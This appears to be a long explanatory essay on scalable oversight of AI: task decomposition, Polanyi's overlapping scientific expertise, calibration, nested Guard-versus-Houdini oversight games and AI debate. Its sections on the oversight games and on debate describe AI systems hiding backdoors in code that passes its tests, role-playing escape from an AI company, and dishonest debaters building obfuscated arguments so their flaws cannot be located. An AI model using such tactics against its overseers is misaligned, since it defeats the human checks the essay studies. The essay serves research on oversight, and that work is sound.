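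They tested the model on 40 popular books from 2020 that it had never seen, and this time paid two people to read each book, write a summary and rate the other summaries out of seven. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored a six and more than 15% scored a five. Its summaries scored well below the human ones on average, and many read like lists of events. Whole-book summaries also scored lower than the summaries at any single step, because mistakes from all the earlier steps carried over into the final summary. More encouragingly, a model trained only on the opening part of each book's tree did about as well on whole books as one trained on the full tree.

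Both experiments addressed the difficulty of judging long texts, and they provide little evidence about judges who lack background knowledge. Ought's experts were experts only because they had read the review, and anyone can judge a summary of a novel after spending a few days reading the book.

### Experiments since 2025

Some newer methods split a task by area of expertise. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) start from the fact that a cardiologist who can't name a patient's disease may still be sure it isn't a heart disease. They assign one specialist to each possible answer to a multiple-choice question. They then pick a specialist at random and ask only whether that specialist's answer is correct, and the reply is usually no.

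With enough of these rejections, people can estimate how accurate an AI system is even if nobody knows the right answers. On questions with K options, a wrong answer will match the rejected option once in every K − 1 times on average. So if the system avoids the rejected option on a share q of the questions, its accuracy is (K − 1)q − (K − 2). A system that avoids it 90% of the time on four-option questions is right about 70% of the time. This method takes more questions than scoring against known answers, nearly four times as many in this example for an equally precise estimate. Patients also can't use it to check their own diagnoses, and all the judges are still specialists.

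Non-experts can judge for themselves whether a plan matches what they want. The system in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* splits a request for a website into a tree of small choices. The user picks or ranks options, or answers "don't care" or "don't know", and the system revises the rest of the tree to fit. This helps the user specify the website but not check its code. In tests on 37 websites, another AI model played the user. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the resulting plans met 55% of the user's requirements, compared with 36% after an ordinary conversation. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gain was smaller, from 57% to 62%. One human non-expert also tried 10 cases, and the plans matched the requirements better as the person made more choices.

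Two experiments in 2026 gave AI-written sub-questions to ordinary people recruited online. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, had GPT-5-mini split each question, answer the parts and rate its confidence. People answered the parts it was unsure of, and the model combined everything into a final answer. Accuracy rose by 10 percentage points on fact-finding questions, 25 on questions about long texts and 18 on very hard exam questions. These gains were measured on about 30 questions or fewer in each set, all chosen because the model was unsure of them. Accuracy did not improve on detecting deception by an AI system. Xu and colleagues suspect that the sub-questions were about the topic of the conversation rather than whether the AI system was being deceptive.

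The larger study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), was less encouraging. It used a similar method on 3,957 questions, with groups of three people voting on each. The groups were right 62.5% of the time without help and 64.5% with the sub-questions. But on the questions that the AI model got wrong when working alone, which are the errors an overseer is there to catch, their accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. One likely reason is that the model had already filled in most of the answers. In one set of questions it supplied 96% of them, so people were mostly reviewing its work. The comparison wasn't controlled, so the sub-questions may not be the whole cause. Still, it shows how a method can raise average accuracy while making people worse at oversight.

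### How errors add up

Even when each part of an argument is easy to judge, the chance of at least one mistake grows with the number of parts. Suppose an argument has 20 steps and lay judges assess each one correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others. They will get all 20 right about 36% of the time (0.95^20). With 100 steps, the figure is 0.6%. To get all 20 right 95% of the time, the judges would need to be about 99.7% accurate on each step.

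The effect of judges' mistakes depends on how their answers are combined. Under Ought's rule, which rejects an argument if any step fails, a sound 20-step argument has a 64% chance of rejection. An argument with one bad step passes only if the judges miss that step and approve the other 19, which happens about 2% of the time. The rule is therefore very cautious, and Ought's best result likewise rejected most true claims and nearly all false ones. That may be acceptable for an editor who can decline to publish, but not for someone who needs answers. The rule also stops being cautious if judges tend to approve whatever they see. Ought's judges showed some of this tendency, rating even false claims as more likely true than not on average.

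Having several people judge each step helps a lot if they make different mistakes. With three independent judges for each step and a majority vote, the chance of getting all 20 steps right rises from 36% to 86%. But if everyone makes the same mistake on 2% of steps, no number of extra judges can raise that chance above 67%.

Spot checks by an expert help only modestly. An expert who correctly re-judges five of the 20 steps, chosen at random, raises the chance that all are right from 36% to 46%. Checking the steps on which the lay judges disagreed will usually do better, but it misses the mistakes they all made, and some arguments have a flaw that nobody can locate. Random checks are more useful for estimating how often the judges are wrong. If an expert re-judges 200 steps from many different arguments and finds 10 mistakes, the lay judges are probably wrong about 5% of the time. Anyone relying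 on the judges can use that rate to work out how long an argument they can handle.

### Errors that appear only in the whole

This arithmetic assumes that an argument is sound if every step is sound. Suppose two judges each check a different drug and correctly conclude that it is safe for a patient. Taking both drugs together could still harm the patient. Adding the sub-question "Do these drugs interact?" solves this case, but someone has to know to ask it. Checking every pair among twenty parts would take 190 checks, and could still miss problems that involve three or more parts.

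Wu and colleagues found errors like this in their book summaries. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand, and the model summarised this as a marriage proposal. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance. A person who checked the summary against that passage alone could easily approve it. The model also had summaries of earlier parts, which generally helped, but a summary keeps only what seemed important at the time. In a mystery, a detail may not matter until the last chapter. A slow build-up of love or resentment may be central to a book but consist of details that are each too small to include in a chapter's summary.

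One reply is that whoever splits the task should adapt to the material, asking new sub-questions as the answers come in. Wu and colleagues think this might help but doubt it would solve everything. Some of what an expert knows about a case may not fit into any sub-question.

The problem is worse when the answers are uncertain. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) considers AI systems that research whether the next AI system is safe. For example, ten papers might each provide evidence that the new system isn't secretly pursuing its own goals, with each result twice as likely if the system is safe as if it isn't. If the papers are independent, a reader who began with even odds would be left with about a 0.1% probability of danger. But all ten might rely on the same assumption about how such systems work. If there is still a 10% chance that this assumption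 is false, and the papers are worthless if it is, then even with no mistake in any single paper, the probability of danger is about 5%, roughly 50 times higher.

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that existing decomposition methods have no good way to combine evidence like this. They also expect experts to keep disagreeing on some sub-questions that require judgement, such as how much an experiment on one model reveals about another. They still think decomposition is worthwhile wherever the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but how often that is true in safety research is an open question. One of their proposals is to have an AI system condense a large body of research into a few new studies instead of splitting it up. Researchers would score these studies by how well another AI system could predict the original conclusions from them. People could then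 read all of the studies together, but they would be relying on the score to show that nothing important was missing.

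## Overseers whose knowledge overlaps

Under decomposition, each judge sees only one piece of the work, so all of them can miss an error that appears only when two pieces are combined. Scientists also have to judge far more work than any one of them understands, but they do it by each following work in neighbouring areas as well as their own. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi described how this works in *The Republic of Science* (1962).

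### Polanyi's overlapping neighbourhoods

Journals reject papers and universities appoint professors based on what Polanyi calls scientific opinion. But no scientist understands more than a tiny fraction of science well, so it's unclear whose opinion this could be.

Polanyi answers that scientists can usually judge somewhat more than their own speciality, including parts of other people's specialities. A kidney specialist, for instance, can assess much of the research on drugs that the kidneys remove from the blood. A pharmacologist who studies those drugs can assess some of the chemistry behind them. The kidney specialist and the chemist may not understand each other's papers at all, but the pharmacologist can tell whether both are doing decent work. Polanyi argues that such chains run through the whole of science, "all the way from astronomy to medicine". Scientific opinion exists only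 in fragments spread over thousands of people, each of whom endorses distant fields at second hand.

Scientists mostly pass a standard of quality along these chains. An astronomer therefore has some reason to believe that people who could spot a bad drug trial have been looking, and that others would notice if those people were incompetent. But the astronomer doesn't learn whether a particular trial reached the right answer. Scientists hold this authority over one another, so nobody above the network certifies it.

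Polanyi compares scientists' cooperation to a team that has to finish a giant jigsaw puzzle quickly. The helpers should work on a single puzzle in sight of each other, so that everyone can respond when a newly placed piece makes another one possible. If each helper had a full duplicate set, the team wouldn't do much better than one good solver. If each worked alone on an equal share of the pieces, the team would fail, because few of one person's pieces would fit together. Polanyi uses the puzzle to explain discovery, but it also applies to checking. The judges in Ought's experiment were like the helpers with separate shares, since nobody who saw only one step could notice that it conflicted with another.

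Scientists can also reject work even when they can't find a mistake in it. In 1947 the physicist Lord Rayleigh published simple experiments that seemed to show that hydrogen atoms striking a metal wire could pass on as much as a hundred electron volts of energy. If true, Polanyi says, this would have been far more revolutionary than the discovery of nuclear fission. The physicists Polanyi asked couldn't fault the experiments, but none of them believed the results or thought the experiments worth repeating, and he thinks they missed nothing by ignoring them. The health editor can't reject an AI system's answer about a drug in this way, because the editor has no background sense of when such an answer is too strange to be true.

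The same habit can suppress good work. Polanyi admits that scientific opinion is sometimes mistaken and may hold back original research for a time, but he accepts the risk because he thinks cranks would otherwise fill the journals. The harm could be greater when overseeing AI, since the most valuable results from a system that knows more than its overseers may look as implausible to them as Rayleigh's did.

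Second-hand trust also becomes less reliable as the chain of people gets longer. If each person has a 95% chance of being right about the next person, independently of the others, five such judgments in a row will all be correct about 77% of the time. A network is more reliable than a single chain because several routes usually connect two fields, though this helps less if all the routes pass through the same few people.

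### The gaps between disciplines

Polanyi wrote as if these overlaps covered all of science. The American psychologist Donald Campbell thought they left gaps, and in 1969 he proposed a "fish-scale model of omniscience". *In Defense of Disciplines* (Jacobs, 2021) describes his diagram, in which each discipline is a tight ball of overlapping specialities, with empty space between the balls for subjects that nobody studied. In his ideal version, the specialities overlap evenly, like the scales of a fish, and leave no subject uncovered.

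According to Hodgson (2022), in *Donald T. Campbell on the institutions of scientific knowledge*, Campbell's remedy was to create focused specialities that cross the boundaries between disciplines. Someone in such a speciality knows as narrow a range of things as any other specialist, but that range covers parts of more than one discipline. Campbell thought it was a mistake to train people in several whole disciplines at once, because good scholarship takes specialisation.

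A team overseeing an AI system could follow the same principle. *Keeping AI Scientist Agents Pointed at Reality* (2025) considers AI systems that do laboratory research. The lead scientist might sense that a proposed mechanism is a little too convenient but lack the time to check every step. Someone reviewing the model might catch citations that don't support its claims but miss that passing a laboratory test has become the goal in itself. A technician might know how easily a measurement goes wrong, which the written protocol doesn't show. Together they may know enough to reject the result. But if they never talk, the scientist who finds the mechanism suspicious won't hear the technician's doubts about the measurement.

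Suppose an AI system's research contains 100 errors, and any overseer able to judge an error misses it 30% of the time. Fifty of the errors fall within one overseer's area, 30 fall where two overseers' areas overlap, and 20 fall in gaps that none of the overseers understand. The overseers will miss about 15 of the 50, 3 of the 30 and all 20 in the gaps. The gaps hold a fifth of the errors but account for more than half of those that get through. Hiring someone who understands the gaps would catch about 14 more errors. Hiring a second person to cover the area with 50 errors would catch about 10 more.

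### Calibrating a neighbour

Overlap also gives scientists a way to decide whom to trust, which the philosopher Kitcher, as Goldman summarises him, calls *calibration*. In *direct calibration*, a scientist judges a colleague's authority by comparing the colleague's views with their own on a subject both know. In *indirect calibration*, the scientist judges someone by the opinions of people who have already passed that test. For example, the kidney specialist who finds the pharmacologist reliable on kidneys can then ask the pharmacologist about the chemist.

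Both kinds of calibration start from the scientist's own opinions about the subject. Goldman uses calibration to contrast the scientist with the novice, who either has no such opinions or has too little confidence in them to use them. The health editor might still be able to start a chain of such judgments near the bottom. The editor may know enough everyday medicine to see that a nurse is careful, the nurse may know which pharmacist gives good advice, and the pharmacist can judge the drug answer. But the whole chain then depends on the editor's limited medical knowledge.

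Even for an expert, calibration is a poor way to recognise someone much better than themselves. Suppose a specialist answers 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly and compares their answers with other people's. The specialist will agree 90% of the time with someone who is always right, 82% of the time with someone who is also right 90% of the time but makes unrelated mistakes, and 100% of the time with someone who makes exactly the same mistakes. Overseers who calibrate AI systems in this way may come to prefer systems that share their errors, a milder version of Nguyen's runaway echo chamber.

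Overseers who find an AI system reliable in the area where their knowledge overlaps with it also have to decide whether to trust it beyond that area. A person who is reliable on one topic is often reliable on the next, since the same training covered both. This is less safe to assume of AI systems. The European Centre's hurricane model, for example, predicted storms' tracks well but their strength very badly.

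### Science as a model for overseeing AI

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, has suggested that the history of science is a useful model for scalable oversight. Scientists keep discovering new truths, and overseers similarly want AI systems to produce true answers that no human can verify. If people can work out what made scientific discovery possible, they may be able to copy it when they train AI systems.

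Hubinger picks out four mechanisms. The most obvious is outcomes, such as whether an idea solves a practical problem or predicts the result of an experiment. Developers already copy this when they reward a model for answers that pass a test. The second is status, which researchers award by judging each other's work. This resembles training a model on grades from another model. The third is scientists' own interest in a problem, which leads many of them to work on it for a long time and then share what they find. The AI equivalent might be to let a model think at length and then train it to reach the same result directly. The fourth is markets. An inventor can raise money before an invention works by convincing investors that it will, and developers could similarly reward a model for ideas that change a good forecaster's predictions.

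Of these, Polanyi thinks scientists' judgements of each other matter most, but Hubinger is sceptical of them. He points to the replication crisis, in which many published findings did not hold up when other researchers repeated the work. Researchers had learned to produce results that reviewers liked, for instance by running many analyses and reporting the one that came out well. Hubinger credits most good science to people working in good faith. He also thinks outcomes can't be the whole explanation, because some fields make progress without new experiments, and people who want only the practical benefit of a discovery have no reason to share it.

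The replication crisis is a serious problem for Polanyi's account. He may be right that overlapping neighbourhoods produce uniform standards, but those standards can be bad. If everyone in a chain accepts the same careless method, they will keep assuring each other that it is fine. Researchers exposed the problem only by repeating experiments. Occasional experiments may be enough to make reviewers judge every claim carefully, since they don't know which ones someone will test, but this is still a conjecture for AI systems.

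Philosophy is a hard case for Hubinger's argument. Experiments and markets rarely settle philosophical questions, and if peer review can't be trusted either, an overseer can rely only on the AI system's good faith, which is what the oversight was supposed to establish. A harsher view is that human institutions make steady progress only where the evidence is so plain that almost anyone can check it. A geologist can answer someone who doubts plate tectonics by collecting more evidence at the Mid-Atlantic Ridge, but philosophers have no comparable source of evidence. If that view is right, science is a good model mainly for the AI work that is already easiest to oversee.

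### When overseers miss the same errors

Extra overseers help only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Suppose three overseers check the same work and each misses 30% of the errors. If their misses are independent, all three will miss only 2.7% of the errors (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3).

Now suppose that half of each overseer's misses come from a blind spot all three share, perhaps because they learned from the same textbook. All three miss those errors, which are 15% of the total. Each also independently misses about 17.6% of the remaining errors, and about half a percent of these get past all three. Together they miss about 15.5% of all errors, nearly six times as many as before. A fourth overseer with the same blind spot would only reduce this to 15.1%, and adding more could not bring it below 15%.

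Replacing one of the three with someone whose misses are unrelated to the others' would help much more. If the newcomer also misses 30% of errors, the group will miss about 5.3%. Even if the newcomer misses 60%, the group will miss 10.6%, which is still less than the original three missed. This is a good argument for Campbell's boundary specialists.

These figures assume that one objection is enough to catch an error. If each overseer also wrongly objects to 10% of sound work, independently, at least one of the three will object to 27% of it. Someone then has to work out which objections are right, which also takes knowledge. Requiring two objections would cut the false alarms to about 3%, but even three fully independent overseers would miss about 22% of the errors.

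### Specialists who can only rule things out

The method that Yin and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026 works even when overseers' knowledge doesn't overlap. Each specialist only confirms or rejects one answer to a multiple-choice question, and the rejections are enough to estimate a model's accuracy.

This works because the researchers choose the specialist at random, so on a question with K options, each of the K − 1 wrong ones is equally likely to be ruled out. If A is the share of questions the model answers correctly and r is how often it picks the ruled-out option, then

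r = (1 − A) ÷ (K − 1), and therefore A = 1 − (K − 1)r.

On 400 questions with four options each, a randomly chosen specialist will confirm an option as correct about 100 times and rule one out about 300 times. If the model picks the ruled-out option on 24 of those 300 questions, r is 8% and the model's estimated accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.08, or 76%.

The estimate is noisy because each match lowers it by three times as much as an ordinary wrong answer would. With n rejections, its variance is (A + K − 2)(1 − A) ÷ n, compared with A(1 − A) ÷ n for n questions whose answers are known. In the example, the standard error, a measure of how far off the estimate is likely to be, is 4.7 percentage points for the 300 rejections and would be 2.5 for 300 known answers. The rejections are still useful because the researchers can combine this estimate with the one from the 100 confirmed answers, giving more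 weight to the more precise one. This lowers the standard error to 3.2 points, from 4.3 for the confirmed answers alone.

Estimates from rejections get much noisier as the number of options grows. Matching the precision of one known answer takes 1 + (K − 2) ÷ A rejections, which is 3.6 in the example. With 16 options and a model that is right 22% of the time, it takes about 65. Yin and colleagues had this problem when they asked a model to read a Japanese company's financial report and identify its industry from 16 options. On a set of 496 reports, rejections alone gave an estimate of the model's accuracy of about 11%, with a standard error of more than 16 points. On a larger set of 3,269 reports, they gave 27%, with a standard error of about six points, while known answers gave 22%. Combining the two kinds of answer gave 23%, with a standard error of under three points.

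The method did better on questions with fewer options or when the model was more accurate. On a set of medical abstracts, the estimate was 69% from rejections and 70% from known answers. With 300 rejections from MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, the estimate for the small model GPT-5-nano was 77%, compared with 78% from the full answer key. Single runs were much less reliable, with a standard error of about eight points.

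No specialists took part in these experiments. Yin's team generated the rejections from known answers, so every rejection was correct and the rejections were spread evenly over the wrong options. Real specialists might say "I'm not sure" whenever an option is tempting. If researchers discarded those replies, most of the remaining rejections would concern implausible options, which a model rarely picks even when it is wrong. If its wrong answers matched the ruled-out option one time in six instead of one in three, a model with a true accuracy of 76% would score 88%. Sending each question to the specialist who looks most relevant could cause the opposite error. If half the model's wrong answers matched the ruled-out option, it would score 64%. Choosing specialists at random prevents the second error but not the first. Yin and colleagues suggest that existing methods for biased or noisy rejections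 could help.

A good estimate for a whole batch is also little help in judging any one answer. In the example, if a specialist rules out an option the model didn't choose, the probability that the model is right rises from 76% to about 83%. To judge a single answer, an editor would have to ask more specialists. Three specialists who each correctly rule out a different option can settle a four-option question by elimination, even if none of them could have named the answer.

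Elimination works only if the right answer is on the list and every specialist's "no" is correct. In Polanyi's network, a neighbour might notice the cardiologist's mistake. In elimination, nobody is in a position to notice it, and Yin and colleagues list overlap between specialists' fields as a complication to deal with. They also suggest adapting the method to open-ended problems such as finding a fault in software. The engineers responsible for each component could confirm that the fault isn't theirs, though they have an obvious motive to say so.

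The rejections can also help improve AI systems. Yin's team used them to score candidates in an automatic search for better ways to prompt and combine models. On three sets of questions, the systems it found beat several designed by hand. But the researchers tried two versions of the score for each search and reported whichever did better, so the advantage may be smaller than it looks.

### Chains of increasingly capable overseers

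Polanyi's scientists judge people at roughly their own level. AI developers also hope to build chains in which a trusted system checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) call this *nested scalable oversight* and try to estimate how often it would succeed.

They treat oversight as a game between a *Guard* and a *Houdini*, a usually stronger player that tries to defeat the oversight. Each player gets an Elo rating, the kind that chess players have. If the Guard's rating is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard wins with probability

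1 ÷ (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

A Guard with the same rating as its opponent has a 50% chance of winning, and a Guard rated 400 points lower has about a 9% chance. These ratings measure skill at one game in one role. To measure general ability, Engels and colleagues use ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

Engels and colleagues assume that skill at a game stays flat until a model is capable enough to play it at all, then rises in a straight line with general ability, and flattens again once there is nothing left to gain. In tic-tac-toe, for example, two perfect players will always draw, however intelligent they are. They tested this assumption on a counting game in which players take turns adding between one and four to a total, and the first to reach 21 wins. The models' results roughly followed the expected pattern.

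Then they turned to four games meant to resemble real oversight, with AI models in every role.

| Game | What the Houdini tries to do | What changes as models become more capable | Estimated success of oversight at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Avoid being voted out by five villagers who don't know which player is the culprit | Both sides improve, villagers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Win over a judge who can't see the source text | Judges improve, debaters don't | 51.7% |
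| Backdoor Code | Hide a harmful behaviour in a program that passes its tests | Both sides improve, attackers faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company in a role-play | Monitors improve, escaping AIs hardly do | 9.4% |

The last column covers a total gap of 400 points in general ability between the first Guard and the final Houdini, using the number of steps that works best. Oversight generally does worse as the gap grows. Debate looks much better than the rest, but a judge picking a side at random would be right half the time.

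The slopes may be more informative than the success rates. In Backdoor Code, more capable models won more often because more of their backdoors worked, not because they were better at hiding the working ones. In Debate, more capable judges judged better, but more capable debaters were no better at winning, which is the pattern a designer of an oversight method would want.

A chain replaces one uneven contest with several closer ones, but the Guards have to win all of them. Whether this helps depends on who has the advantage when the two sides are equally capable. Suppose the final system is 800 points above the first overseer, and skill at the game rises point for point with general ability. If the Guard's role carries a 400-point advantage, oversight succeeds 9% of the time with a single step and 33% with a chain of four. If neither role has an advantage, it succeeds 1% of the time with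 a single step and 0.3% with four. Engels and colleagues prove that one step is best in the evenly balanced case, and their calculations suggest the same when the Houdini has the advantage. So a chain helps only when checking is already easier than evading the check, as it is easier to check a sudoku than to get a wrong grid past the checker.

Engels and colleagues compare their aims with the safety standards for nuclear reactors, which in the US call for less than one chance in 10,000 of core damage per year. Their own success rates fall far short of this, but the rates may not transfer to real systems. They played only single steps of each game and calculated the results for whole chains, assuming that the steps don't affect one another. The models were also told to be deceptive. Most of the backdoors were simple enough that a person would often spot them, and role-playing an escape is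 very different from escaping. The rates also apply only where the stronger system is trying to defeat its overseer. If it isn't, the overseer has to catch ordinary mistakes, which don't adapt to avoid detection.

These chains lack one of the main strengths of Polanyi's network, in which a scientist with poor judgement has several neighbours who might notice. In nested oversight, each system has only one overseer, the system below it, and a system that fools its overseer goes on to judge the next.

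### Where people's knowledge still overlaps with an AI system's

This approach depends on someone being able to judge at least part of what an AI system does. Scores on GPQA suggest that models now beat specialists at exam questions in the specialists' own fields. A cardiologist, for example, may soon have no topic on which their judgement is more reliable than the system's, which would seem to leave no one who knows enough to check even part of its work.

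An overseer who knows less than the system can still help find its mistakes. Suppose a specialist is right on 90% of 1,000 yes-or-no questions and an AI system is right on 99%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on about 108 questions. The system will be right on 99 of those, but the other nine are nine of its ten mistakes. Other people can then test or look more closely at those 108 answers instead of all 1,000. The benefit shrinks if the specialist and the system learned the same falsehoods, because they will agree on them.

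How much overlap remains probably also depends on the type of work. When research ends in an experiment, people have a result to check. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* raises more concern about conceptual research, where people mostly have to evaluate a claim by thinking about it, which it considers a comparatively weak method. It proposes having AI systems do large amounts of empirical work first, including tests of evaluation methods, and then using the improved methods to evaluate the conceptual work. This resembles indirect calibration, since people would start with the work they can judge best and use it to assess work they are less able to judge.

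Overseers also need to see how the AI system reached its result. *Keeping AI Scientist Agents Pointed at Reality* points out that someone who sees only a final recommendation can't tell how many failed attempts came before it. A finding that appeared once in fifty tries can look the same as one that appeared every time. Polanyi's puzzle-solvers could watch each other place every piece, but the overseer of an AI system often gets a finished section. A full record of the system's attempts would help if someone has time to read it.

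The scientists in Polanyi's network also have to train their replacements, who spend years learning a field from them before working independently. If AI systems open up new areas of knowledge faster than people can learn to judge them, the nearest neighbour competent to check a system's work will often be another AI system. People might still check the weakest of these systems themselves, but they would rely on the kind of chain that Engels and colleagues modelled to check the others.

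## Letting two AI systems argue before a lay judge

When only another AI system knows enough to check an AI system's work, a layperson can judge an argument between the two. In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this as a way to train AI systems. Only the winner earns a reward, so each system gains by exposing the other's mistakes. The judge has to recognise the errors that the systems point out, but doesn't have to find them. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show where this holds.

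### Halving a sum

Suppose an AI system called Alice claims that a list of 1,024 numbers adds up to 52,000, and another system, Bob, says this is wrong. So that the judge doesn't have to add up the whole list, the rules require Alice to state separate totals for the first and last 512 numbers. The judge checks that these two totals add up to 52,000. If 52,000 is wrong, at least one of the half-totals must be wrong too, and Bob, who has done the addition, says which. Alice then splits that half into two groups of 256 and gives a total for each, and Bob picks again. After ten rounds, only one number is left. Alice has to claim that the 387th number is 61, and the judge can see from the list that it is 51.

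The judge has done ten easy additions and looked up one number, instead of 1,023 additions. If Alice's total had been right, Bob couldn't have won, because her figures would have been correct whichever half he disputed. Irving and colleagues use the same pattern to count the prime numbers in a range.

Debates on ordinary questions can also stay short, because they follow a single line of argument. In an example from the same paper, two debaters argue about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate leaves out other considerations, such as the beaches. If Alice had switched to Hawaii halfway through, she would have lost, because Bali was a good enough reply to her first answer, Alaska.

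These rules differ from those of a courtroom. Neither system has to defend a falsehood, and both may give the same answer. A debater may also argue that the question can't be settled. Refuting one of an opponent's points is enough to win, which keeps debates short but may feel unnatural to human judges. If Bob makes one moving point and one weaker one, and Alice shows the weaker one was misleading, the judge may still side with Bob.

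### What a judge can settle in theory

Irving and colleagues use the theory of computation to estimate how far debate could extend a judge's reach. A judge who works alone can settle questions that are quick to answer. If one AI system proposes a solution, the judge can also settle questions whose solutions are quick to check, the class NP. A reply from a second system extends this further. Alice now wins if she can make a statement that the judge will accept no matter how Bob replies. In symbols, she wins question q if

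∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

which means that there is a statement x such that, for every reply y, the judge H says yes. More rounds add more alternations of "there is" and "for every".

If the number of rounds can grow with the size of the question, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it took longer than the age of the universe. One of them is perfect play in Go with a limited number of moves. An amateur can't tell whether a champion's move is good, but if two perfect players continue from there to the end, the amateur can count the score.

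The result assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge follows a quick procedure without making mistakes. Irving and colleagues offer it only as an analogy for debates between real AI systems and human judges. The debaters also can't fake what they show the judge. In the sum example, the judge can look at the list.

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate how few bits (ones and zeros) of a debate the judge has to read. The number grows with the logarithm of the input's size, so squaring the size only doubles the reading. For an input of a million bits, they put the number at around 20.

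In this method, Alice writes out every step of her calculation, and Bob gives the number of one step he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's number, then looks up what Alice wrote for that step and for the two earlier results that feed into it. If the calculation has a million steps, Bob's number takes 20 bits and the three lookups take one bit each, so the judge reads 23 bits in total, while Alice's full record is more than a million bits long. For a trillion steps, the judge would read 43 bits.

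Those figures again assume debaters with unlimited computing power, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debates between real language models would come close to the same figures. The figures also measure how much the judge reads, but not how hard the material is to understand. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a mathematical proof thousands of pages long. Alice says that Lemma 23.8 is the first mistake, and Bob says it follows trivially from Theorem 14.2 by Definition 17.6. A judge who doesn't know most of these terms can't decide yet, so the debate has to continue.

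Debate therefore helps more directly with volume and length than with a judge's lack of background knowledge. If a debate about the drug answer came down to whether the official label warns against a certain dose for people with weak kidneys, the health editor could settle it by reading the label. If it came down to how quickly damaged kidneys clear the drug from the blood, the debaters would have to keep going until they reached something a layperson can check, which may not exist.

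### Flaws that neither side can find

Bob won the debate about the sum because he knew which half was wrong. If he had been guessing, and Alice had lied about only one number, he would have had to guess right ten times in a row to catch her, a chance of one in 1,024.

This turned out to be a problem when researchers tried debate with people in all the roles. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues say they aim to help non-expert evaluators get correct and helpful answers from experts. Barnes and Christiano followed in 2020 with *Debate update*, which reports the results of debates about physics problems. They recruited judges online and accepted only those who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly but got at least one easy physics question wrong.

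Dishonest debaters found many ways to cheat, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. For example, a debater could say something ambiguous early on and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. With AI debaters, the remedy is to save a copy of the system when it makes the statement. The opponent can later question the copy about what the statement meant, and the copy has no record of the debate after that point.

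None of the rule changes solved the problem of *obfuscated arguments*, which are long arguments with a flaw that even a capable opponent cannot locate. Barnes and Christiano illustrate them with RSA-2048, a number hundreds of digits long. A quick test proves that it is a product of smaller numbers, but finding those factors would take far too much computation. To deny that they exist, a dishonest debater can choose a number X and claim that the number has no factors below X and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but an honest opponent cannot reliably tell which, because anyone who could would also be able to find the factors.

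A judge might learn to distrust this particular argument because it looks odd. But Barnes and Christiano also give a general recipe. To defend a false answer F, the dishonest debater picks a related claim A that is about 50% likely to be true, then argues that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these statements is wrong, the first if A is false and the second if A is true, but neither debater knows which. The dishonest debater then defends each statement in the same way, using a new claim that is also about 50% likely to be true. After ten levels the argument has 1,024 steps, one of which is false, and the honest debater can only guess at every split.

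The judge can't reject every long argument that a single false step would ruin, because honest arguments often depend on every step too. A dishonest opponent can always insist that an honest argument must contain a mistake somewhere. Random checks barely help, because checking 100 steps of a 1,024-step argument would find a single false step only about 10% of the time.

An honest expert may recognise that an argument is suspicious but be unable to explain why in terms a layperson can check. For example, an experienced physicist may feel that an approach will get messy, but the judge cannot weigh that intuition. Barnes and Christiano think experts are justified in being 90% confident far more often than they can justify that confidence to a layperson with a step-by-step argument written in a reasonable time.

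The PSPACE result avoids all this by assuming that debaters have unlimited computing power and so can always find the flaw. Real debaters can't always find it, and Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges can essentially trust only arguments that are small enough for the debaters to search or robust enough to survive a few mistakes.

### Replies to obfuscated arguments

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed debates that an honest system can win with a realistic amount of computing, even against a dishonest one with vastly more. But the debaters must write out the full argument in steps that a human could judge. For a large computer program, this would mean explaining how and why every piece of it works.

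*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) changes what the opponent has to do. Alice, the *prover*, splits her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the *estimator*, only has to say how likely each of these is to be true. Alice then picks a claim whose probability she thinks Bob got wrong and says whether his number is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that claim, and in the last round the judge decides directly whether the remaining claim is true. Along the way, the judge checks that Bob's probabilities for the smaller claims fit his probability for the larger one. Each round counts for more than all the earlier ones together, so Bob can't lie at the start and escape by telling the truth later.

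Bob can now respond to an argument made with the recipe for obfuscated arguments by saying that A has a 50% chance of being true, and that if A is true, "A implies F" has no chance of being true. Together these estimates imply that F is false, and Bob doesn't have to say which statement is wrong. To win, Alice would have to show that one of his estimates is off in a particular direction. She doesn't know where the flaw is either, so she can do no better than a coin toss.

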